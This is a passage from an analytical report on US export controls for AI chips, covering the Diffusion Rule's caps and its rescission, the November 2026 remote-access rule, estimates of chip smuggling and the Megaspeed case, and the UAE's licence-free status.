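| Small orders, one owner, one year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 5 × 10^24 |
| National cap | 790 million | 49,900 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| National cap, doubled | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
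| Approved middle-group operator, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Approved middle-group operator, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 | 8.3 × 10^26 |
| Approved middle-group operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 9.8 × 10^26 |

A country at its cap could therefore have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 59 days, even though the rule was supposed to keep the middle group behind the frontier. This calculation assumes that one developer gets every chip in the country, puts them all in one place, and uses none for experiments or for serving users. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 35 times as much compute as the cap allowed an entire country.

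Harithas is only partly right to argue that the caps would have shrunk as chips improved, on the grounds that 49,900 H100s come to only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,200 of its GB300s. The caps were set in TPP, which measures computing power, so a country could have had roughly the same total with fewer of the newer chips. Its cap would, however, have shrunk relative to the world's AI compute. If that compute keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, a fixed cap loses about nine tenths of its relative size in two years.

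### The control on model weights

The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. Exporting them would need a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for destinations outside the partner group. Companies from the United States and partner countries could still store their own models in most of the world if they met security conditions. The rule did not restrict customers in any country from using such models over the internet.

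The control also applied to weights produced abroad on chips under US export law, which was the important part for a country trying to build its own model. An Emirati company that trained a closed model of this size on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi would have needed American permission to send it to a data centre in Kenya.

Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less capable than the best open one. A developer could also fine-tune an open model and keep the result closed, as long as the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP or 25% of the total training compute, whichever was higher. The largest fine-tuning example in the previous section, at 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, is far below that limit.

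The rule's 10^26 FLOP threshold for controlling model weights would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. BIS left smaller models out because their weights were already stored around the world and such models were available from foreign sources, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts had expected the next generation, trained with 10^26 FLOP, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

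### The case for the rule

BIS wanted the clusters that train the most capable models to be in the United States or in countries it trusted, and it wanted to know where the other large clusters were. It worried most about theft and diversion, and saw some risk even in allied countries. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, pointed out in the ChinaTalk discussion that BIS had limited means of enforcement and no list of the world's data centres, so it could hardly find diverted chips by inspecting sites. Licensing every large shipment would have produced such a list. The caps also meant fewer spare chips in loosely supervised countries, which reduced the number that could go missing even if BIS caught no one.

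Chinese companies can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them, and the rule only partly addressed this weakness. Buyers in partner countries had to promise not to rent out enough compute for a firm from outside the group to train a model above the 10^26 threshold, but smaller rentals stayed legal. The caps would have helped indirectly by limiting the number of chips available to rent.

### The case against it

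Many governments in the middle group took offence. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that the rule had sent a message to 120 nations that they couldn't necessarily count on America for AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Defenders of the rule could answer that most of these countries would have lost little, since more than three quarters of AI data centre capacity was in the United States and the partner countries, and few others were close to needing 50,000 H100s. Some would have gained. The UAE, which needed a licence for every chip, could have bought small orders without one and would have had a clear route to larger amounts.

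That answer works for most of the middle group but not for Malaysia or India. At 1.4 kW per chip, a full national cap of H100s would draw about 70 MW, or 2% of the capacity Malaysia expected to have by 2027. Nearly all of the country's AI plans would have depended on approved operators. Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion there, would probably have exceeded its 7% limit. The answer also doesn't address Poland's complaint. Poland had few chips to lose, but it is a NATO ally that had strongly supported American security policy, and the rule publicly classed it as less trustworthy than Spain.

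The American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD argued that the limits would drive customers to China. This was unlikely in the short run. Harithas cites a speed of 280–400 trillion operations per second for Huawei's best AI chip at the time, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's newest. China was also expected to make only 1.8 million of Huawei's chips by the end of 2025, and its own companies wanted them. Harithas thinks a slower shift is more plausible, in which middle-group countries build on open-weight models, partly because US controls didn't apply to models whose weights had been published. China was already the largest contributor of such models. The worry is reasonable, and Chinese companies have since made many of the best open-weight models, but the rule can't have contributed much to this because BIS never enforced the caps.

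The paperwork was heavy. A licence application needed a firm purchase order, and a licence normally lasted one year. An operator seeking approval had to meet 19 sets of requirements, from staff vetting to the disposal of old chips. Large cloud companies could manage this, and one approval would have replaced many separate licences for them. Goodrich doubted that a small cloud company in Nepal could, but asked whether it should be building an AI data centre at all. Some of these projects probably were a poor use of public money, but the country's own finance ministry should judge that, not an American export office.

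Many data centres would have stayed in the middle group, but delay would also have led American companies to own more of the chips inside them. Data centre developers borrow heavily and need paying customers soon after they open. A Malaysian developer waiting for approval would therefore have had a strong reason to lease its building to Microsoft or Google, which could fill it with chips under their own approvals.

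### May 2025 and the deals that followed

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told enforcement staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security not to enforce the rule. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) mainly cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had reduced to "second-tier status". The bureau promised a replacement. The European Commission welcomed the decision and said that all EU countries should be able to buy advanced chips without limits.

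The press release did not repeal the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, confirmed this in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. For a year and a half, exporters who shipped beyond the caps relied on the government's word that it would not enforce them.

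In practice the 2023 controls applied again. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the number of countries that needed licences at about 40. India, Malaysia and Poland could again buy chips without limits on quantity. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes BIS guidance clarifying that Chinese companies still needed licences in every country.

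The administration negotiated terms with the Gulf states one country at a time. Saudi Arabia and the UAE agreed to invest in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that their licences required them to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent at home. The Diffusion Rule had required security measures but no financial commitments.

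### The draft of March 2026

In early 2026, the Commerce Department tried to turn this approach into a general rule. It sent a draft to other agencies in late February, and Alper and Nellis of Reuters described it on 5 March. It had no list of exempt partners, so France and Japan would have needed licences too, and the conditions became stricter with the size of the installation:

- Below 1,000 chips, a buyer could avoid the licence if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that prevented them from forming a cluster.
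- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give assurances to the US government.
- For up to 200,000, American officials might also visit the site.
- From 200,000 upwards, the US could demand security guarantees or investment in American AI data centres.

Reports differ on the top step. Reuters described investment and security guarantees as alternatives. According to TrendForce's summary, Bloomberg reported that the United States would demand both, and that the draft did not set the ratio for the "matching" investment. Bloomberg also specified that the threshold applied to GB300s owned by one company in one country.

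At Harithas' conversion rate, 200,000 GB300s have about 15 times the computing power of the old national cap. The draft would therefore have let middle-group countries negotiate for much larger clusters than the cap allowed, but it would have ended the partners' freedom to buy without permission. Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the Institute for Progress, thought the draft could help curb smuggling and make the largest clusters more secure. He also thought the licence requirements were too broad, and worried that the administration wanted them more for leverage over allies than for security.

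The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules but ruled out a return to the Biden framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It said it might formalise the approach it took in its Middle East deals. On 13 March it withdrew the draft without giving a reason. *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026) quotes a former official who attributed the withdrawal to disagreement within the administration, and reports that people familiar with the draft had found it burdensome too. On 16 March the department invited groups of American companies to propose complete AI technology packages for export, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

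### Planning a cluster under each system

Suppose a middle-group government had decided in early 2025 to build the cluster of 32,500 H100s from the previous section, which can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Under the Diffusion Rule, the cluster would have used 65% of the national cap. The government could have expected approval, and it could have checked how much of the cap other buyers had used in the public tally on BIS's page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would also have known that a second cluster of the same size had to wait until 2028 unless it gave assurances or found an approved operator. Poor countries had the same cap as rich ones and did not have to offer anything for it.

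Bargaining sets no fixed limit on the number of chips a country can buy, which suits the few countries that want several hundred thousand and have the money to make an attractive offer. The servers for the example cluster cost about $1.8 billion, and matching that dollar for dollar would mean investing another $1.8 billion in the United States. The investor would own American assets that might earn a return, so Tom's Hardware overstates the burden when it describes such terms as a doubling of costs. But a government that can barely pay for the cluster can't also make the matching investment.

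Negotiations also take an unpredictable amount of time. A chip is useful for frontier training for only about four years, so a year of talks over a new chip uses up a quarter of that time.

A published formula is in principle much better for planning than a negotiated deal, especially for countries with little to offer in a negotiation. But the Diffusion Rule's formula lasted four months, and its timetable ran only to 2027, while a data centre can take several years to build and then needs new chips. A deal may last longer if both sides have money at stake in it, though a later administration can reopen that too.

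After May 2025, countries outside the 2023 list could buy chips freely, but no formula or deal assured them that this would continue. The March draft would have required licences for all of them, but it disappeared 15 days after it was first listed. In November 2026, BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in a new regulation that took effect three days after its release and extended licensing to five more countries. A government can protect itself against such changes by taking delivery of its chips early, but only if the data centre and its power supply are ready.

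## The November 2026 rule on rented compute and the five countries it names

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation that repealed the Diffusion Rule, is mainly about chips that Chinese companies rent. American law already required a licence to sell these companies advanced chips anywhere in the world, but they could rent time on the same chips in Malaysia. The regulation, in force since 19 November, is meant to close that gap. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while BIS collects comments, which it will do until 19 January 2027.

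For a year after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it was unclear whether sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still needed licences. BIS issued guidance in May 2026 that they did, because the requirement dated from 2023 and had never depended on the Diffusion Rule. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a source in the chip supply chain who thought that hundreds of thousands of chips had been sold without licences while the requirement was unclear. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, since the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement by letter. If its resellers were also following the requirement, the source's figure is too high. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had.

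### What suppliers and data centres must do

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any foreign data centre that it knows will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 760 H100s deliver about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same chips more than ten years. The Diffusion Rule let a single buyer import more than twice the 12 million TPP each year without a licence. Fine-tuning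 remains easy below the new limit, since even fully fine-tuning Kimi K2 needs only about 200 H100s.

An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's compute across "linked data centres", which share resources and balance their work as a single system, because BIS adds up their capacity. Ten unconnected sites with 700 H100s each would apparently fall outside the rule. They would be nearly useless for one large training run, but a Chinese company could still serve users from them.

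The duty to get a licence continues after the chips are delivered. Suppose a Johor data centre buys chips for Malaysian customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer. BIS treats that change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs a licence even if another company imported the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says a licence is also needed when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a restricted company. Export law often exempts foreign goods that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers of foreign-made servers with American chips can't rely on that exemption if they know of a forbidden use.

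"Knowing" includes being aware that something is very likely. Suppliers therefore have to ask data centre operators who their customers are and who owns those customers, and keep records of the answers. If an operator won't or can't answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before it ships anything.

Data centres that already served restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that they may "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case.

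The rule has an exception for computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a user. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and systems that generate new content don't qualify. The exception is important for ByteDance because TikTok depends on a recommender system and the company also develops large language models. The same kinds of chips can do both jobs, so enforcing the exception's limits requires checking what the chips are running.

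The repeal of the Diffusion Rule removed its country caps and its control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so those made in Taiwan remain subject to American law (National Law Review, 2026).

### Buying a cluster in Malaysia or Brazil

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries, whether or not the customer is Chinese. BIS says the five "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and can add others. Such licences were already required for about 40 countries.

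Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. Their suppliers only have to send BIS a monthly report on who bought which chips, how many, and where they went. The two requirements together treat a Malaysian company and an American cloud company next door as follows:

| Transaction in Malaysia | Malaysian company or ministry | American cloud company |
|---|---|---|
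| Buying 27 H100s for fine-tuning | Licence | No licence, monthly report by the supplier |
| Buying 32,500 H100s for a 10^26 FLOP run | Licence | No licence, monthly report by the supplier |
| Selling chips on to a Malaysian buyer | Licence | Licence |
| Renting chips to a Malaysian ministry | No licence | No licence |
| Renting more than 760 H100s to a Chinese company | Licence | Licence |

The rule is harder on a small Malaysian or Brazilian buyer than the Diffusion Rule would have been. A university could have bought 27 H100s under the old exception for small orders, which the new rule abolished. The comparison is less clear for a ministry that wants 32,500. Its order no longer has to fit under a national cap, but BIS has published no quantity that it will normally approve. BIS will weigh American security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's export controls and its cooperation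 on enforcement. It can therefore delay a sound project because Washington is unhappy with the country's customs service.

Waiting for a licence to buy chips is expensive because they become outdated quickly. An American company operating in the same country can order chips immediately and rent them to a ministry there without a licence. Under the rule, Malaysian and Brazilian developers can therefore still rent compute, but it is harder for them to own it. Renting may also cost more over several years.

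Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) reports that ABES, which represents about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, warned of unequal competition with the subsidiaries of American firms. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that the bank Kenanga expects demand in Malaysia to move towards American customers and operators without Chinese links. Kenanga expects little harm to Malaysian builders because they already work mostly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

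For now, even a buyer who is ready to apply for a licence may be unable to get servers. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports, citing people who know of the order, that Nvidia told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. The sources could not say whether the halt was temporary. An executive at a cloud company complained that nobody knew how to apply for a licence during the 90 days.

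### The data centres in Johor and Batam

Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, and Batam, a nearby Indonesian island, both have land close to Singapore's networks and customers. Using Epoch AI's data, ChinaTalk counts about 0.7 million H100e added between January and October 2026 at sites there whose tenants are probably Chinese. Three sites in Johor, two run by DayOne and one by Bridge Data Centres, have about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site in Batam.

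Industry sources quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. That roughly matches the 600 MW or so that the 0.7 million H100e would use if they were all B200s drawing 2 kW each. The two figures don't cover exactly the same places or kinds of computing, but they suggest that the sites are as large as ChinaTalk estimates.

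An early example of developers using such places without moving any chips became public in 2025. Fortune (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home.

ChinaTalk estimates that China rents roughly 1.2 million H100e abroad, about a fifth of its total compute and a third of what it can use to train advanced models. The training share is higher because rented chips are in larger clusters. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative, and the exact shares are unreliable. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, the total is about 6 million, more than twice the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk has given elsewhere.

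The demand was large. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to BIS for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled the rented supply. BIS returned the applications without a decision. Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, after American officials raised concerns.

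### Estimates of smuggling

The licence requirement for the five countries is aimed at smuggling, which moves chips to China, whereas renting leaves them where the supplier sent them.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. It worked from both the export side and the Chinese side. For the export side, it started with the roughly 282,000 H100e that prosecutors or journalists say went missing. It then lowered that total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undetected cases, assuming that the authorities and the press find between 10% and 80% of all smuggling. This gave a middle estimate of 530,000 H100e.

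At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports and arrived at 700,000. Its final figure is a weighted blend of the two estimates.

The two agree, which is encouraging, but both rest on guesses about what nobody has seen. Two cases, the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, also account for about nine tenths of the listed total, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

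Trade statistics provide separate but weaker evidence. Malaysia's export records for 2024–25 are missing $3.2 billion of servers. If these were all eight-chip H200 servers at $450,000 each, they would contain about 57,000 chips. That is less than a tenth of Epoch AI's middle estimate, so the gap can't by itself support the larger totals.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed International imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS, an American non-profit that studies illicit trade, describes a complicated ownership structure and owners who may have ties to China (C4ADS, 2026). Later reports put the company's purchases at $7.5 billion or more. Megaspeed denies breaking the rules.

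In November 2026 the case came to involve Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On 8 November it became public that he had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. China rejects the allegation. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Infobae's *Brasil representaría un riesgo de desviar tecnología hacia China, según EE.UU* (2026) reports that President Trump said Jensen Huang had not endangered national security. Trump then pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him, and he returned later that month.

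The scandal explains the rule's timing better than the need for it. Chen reports in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that the Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and that the company openly advertised remote access on its website. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is part of Commerce, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

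Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025. It gave Alice Huang a stern warning for providing inaccurate information to the police and barred her from returning, but did not investigate her for espionage. BIS officials inspected Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025. Singapore's ministers say American agencies and Supermicro then gave them little help. On 24 November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its trade blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

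### How far the rule could delay Chinese laboratories

ChinaTalk modelled how much later Chinese companies would reach a given amount of frontier compute because of the rule. It counted only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including those rented abroad. In its model, every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. If that rate holds over the whole range, stopping half of rented compute would delay China by five or six months, and stopping all of it by nearly a year.

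The largest unknown is how much rented compute the rule will stop, which accounts for about half of the spread in ChinaTalk's results. The amount depends on how many licences BIS approves and how many customers hide behind intermediaries.

A rough calculation gives a shorter delay if the loss happened today. If China lost a third of its frontier compute at once and the rest grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's total, it would make up the loss in about four months. ChinaTalk's figure for 2028 is higher, probably because it assumes that Chinese companies would have rented a growing share of their compute, or that their other sources will grow more slowly.

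A delay in compute is also longer than the resulting delay in capability. By the formula Ho and colleagues fitted to AI benchmarks, training with a third less compute sets a developer back by only about six weeks. The formula leaves out the experiments a laboratory would no longer have the compute to run, which would lengthen the real delay, though distillation from American models would shorten it. Serving many users also takes large clusters, so the rule may hurt Chinese companies' business abroad more than it hurts their best model.

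### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS used to tell cloud companies that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. Having supported the bill, BIS will have some trouble arguing that it already had this power.

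BIS answers that the rule is a "logical extension" of existing controls on chips for Chinese companies. It regulates the hardware and sets conditions on its use, as export licences often do. This argument is strong when a supplier ships new chips, but much weaker when a Malaysian operator accepts a new customer for chips it already owns, because no hardware moves.

BIS also claims that some past rentals were illegal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that the 2023 rule never plainly covered computing delivered as a service, and that companies built an industry on the belief that it didn't. WilmerHale describes a narrower claim, that an existing requirement applies if a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's compute. Nvidia had told its cloud partners to keep Chinese business to 49%, just below that threshold. BIS now wants companies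 that exceeded it to report themselves.

### Enforcement and the choice of countries

ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will enforce the rule firmly now that Jensen Huang is back at Nvidia. BIS expects only about a hundred additional licence applications a year, which seems low when Malaysia alone has 117 approved data centre projects, even if many of them use no controlled chips. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, warned that a broad reading of the recommender exception could make it "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The exception could matter to DayOne, which gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes that company to be ByteDance. The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent compute in Virginia.

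But private companies have reacted faster than the government. Besides Nvidia's halt on shipments, banks stopped issuing about $500 million of credit to Aolani, a Singaporean company that planned to rent chips to ByteDance. A lender can't easily finance a data centre if serving its main customer may become illegal in February. The rule may therefore work for a while without much enforcement, until companies learn how strict BIS is.

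Of the five countries, Malaysia is the easiest to justify including because it has the largest sites. Indonesia has compute in Batam, and Megaspeed's network reached into Singapore and Thailand. Singapore's trade figures are less suspicious than they look. Nvidia books 22% of its chip sales there and only 1% of the chips are used in the country, but most of the rest go straight from the factory to customers elsewhere. Brazil's inclusion is much harder to explain because, by ChinaTalk's count, at most a few per cent of overseas compute with Chinese tenants is outside Johor in Malaysia, and most of that is in Batam.

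BIS could reply that Chinese demand will move elsewhere once renting compute in Southeast Asia becomes difficult, and that a licence requirement works best if it is in place before the data centres are built. But that reasoning would apply to many other countries with cheap power and loose supervision.

Exempting American buyers is defensible because US courts can reach them and their headquarters, but that doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In the largest case on Epoch AI's list, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American company, of diverting $2.5 billion in chips.

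### The governments' responses

Malaysia has the most to lose. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The bank CIMB estimates that growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, in which data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of current construction is postponed (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*).

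Malaysia's government promised to comply and opened talks with Washington. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani also wants the United States to vet buyers itself and tell Malaysia which companies plan to bring in chips. He said he had seen no documents proving that tenants had re-exported chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Malaysia has required permits to export American AI chips since July 2025, but it doesn't require a licence to import them and has never required data centres to reveal their customers.

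The ministry now plans to legally require data centres to report their electricity consumption and how many GPUs they import, counting only GPUs under US export control, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). It also intends to collect information about customers, which it does not yet have. A separate data centre bill should reach parliament in 2027, after the American deadline.

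Disclosure would give Malaysia its first official data on who uses its compute, but the data won't be easy to collect. Many operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some rent out only space, power and cooling, and may not know who uses the servers, including anyone who logs in from Shenzhen.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against companies that use Singapore to evade them. He added that the government knows exactly how the chips in Singapore's own data centres are deployed and can arrange for American officials to check, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. In return, Singapore wants what its ministers call "trusted access" for local companies. It can probably make a better case for this than its neighbours because it has relatively few chips to account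 for.

Brazil set up a task force to measure the rule's effects and has not ruled out negotiating or contesting it, but Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* found little alarm within the government in the first days. Officials recognised that the United States controls the supply of these chips, which leaves Brazil with few ways to press its objection.

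## How the United Arab Emirates gained licence-free access to chips

In July 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) received better terms for access to chips than any other Gulf state, after about two years of bargaining. It was not among the five countries that BIS singled out that November. Most of the bargaining concerned G42, a company founded in Abu Dhabi in 2018 that builds data centres, sells cloud computing and develops AI. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Its subsidiary Core42 runs the cloud business.

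### From Huawei to Nvidia

G42 used to run on Huawei equipment and own shares in ByteDance, which became a serious problem once the October 2023 controls covered the UAE. It gave up both in 2024, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. That year Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion and took a seat on its board. Abu Dhabi as a whole did not break with China. June Park, a political economist quoted by the business news service EnterpriseAM, notes that the state funds Adia and Mubadala still invest there, which may be one reason Washington has approved individual Emirati companies rather than all of them.

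In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. Under the terms reported in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE would get Nvidia's chips and other American technology. In return, it would cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The governments also announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary version of the deal let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country.

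In late 2025 the United States gave its first approval, allowing G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, about a third of what the company would have received each year under the reported plan. The first deliveries were reported in May 2026.

Between the approval and the deliveries, G42 offered to let American officials monitor its chips. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a House committee in February that G42 would track the chips cryptographically and verify who was using them, so that officials in Washington could check that nobody had improper access to its clusters (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). The scheme was voluntary, and G42 had so far announced only that it intended to build it.

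### The rule of 10 July 2026

In July BIS gave the UAE a standing legal status under which the main buyers no longer needed licences. American export law sorts countries into groups, and the UAE had been in those for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missiles (D:4). The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved it from both to Country Group A:5, which contains the United States' closest partners in export control.

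At that time BIS enforced its licence requirement for AI chips only in certain D groups, and it exempted countries that were also in A:5. The move alone would therefore have freed every non-Chinese buyer in the UAE. BIS prevented this by keeping a separate licence requirement for the UAE and waiving it only if the recipient and all end users are on a list of approved entities. The result is as follows:

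| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | None |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Licence, with favourable review | None |
| Everyone else, including state-owned companies | Licence | None |

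The rule sets no limit on the number of chips and doesn't mention the division between G42 and American companies that Reuters had reported. Anthropic is not on the list. ADNOC, the state oil company, is also not on it, because the exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations. A company can apply to BIS to join the list, and the commerce secretary must consult the secretary of state and the national security adviser and decide within 30 days.

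BIS promised MGX "favourable" treatment only in the introduction to the rule, not in the regulation itself, so MGX still has to apply for each purchase, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

BIS justified the change mainly by the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its status as a Major Defense Partner and its investments in the United States. It also mentioned its export control officer in the country, who works with local authorities against smuggling. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the rule to Washington's strategy towards Iran, and to new revenue for American technology companies. Saudi Arabia, which received the same 35,000-chip approval in 2025, still needs a licence.

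Critics worried that Chinese companies would rent the new capacity (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate, and his company argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

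The critics' objection had some merit in July. The law firm Covington explains that the approved companies remained subject to BIS's other restrictions. But the restriction on training models for Chinese customers applied only when the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, so it did not cover ordinary commercial models. The November rule on rented compute has since closed most of this gap. Its limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 200 GB300s, less than 1% of the number that G42 had permission to buy in 2025.

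### What "becoming a US company" could mean

G42 and Core42 lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless BIS renews their approval or they "become U.S. companies", a phrase the rule does not define. Export control lawyers told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause and did not know whether to take it seriously.

The least demanding reading is that G42 has to incorporate in an American state. Sheikh Tahnoon could then keep control, but American law would apply to the company directly. A US court can order an American company to hand over data stored anywhere in the world. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa on the promise that they keep legal control of their data. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, thinks becoming an American company would ruin that offer.

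Leber may overstate how much is left to lose. Core42's "sovereign" public cloud, which more than 47 Abu Dhabi government entities use, is built on Microsoft's Azure, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE pushes sovereign AI as regulated sectors accelerate adoption* (2026). Core42 adds its own controls on where data is stored and who can access it, but an American company already supplies the underlying service. The damage would be greater for data centres that G42 runs without an American partner.

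On a stricter reading, American investors would have to own most of G42. The company seems to take this possibility seriously. In July The Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September Bloomberg reported talks about a majority stake. Abu Dhabi would get money for the shares but lose the power to decide who uses the chips, which is the main reason for having a national AI company.

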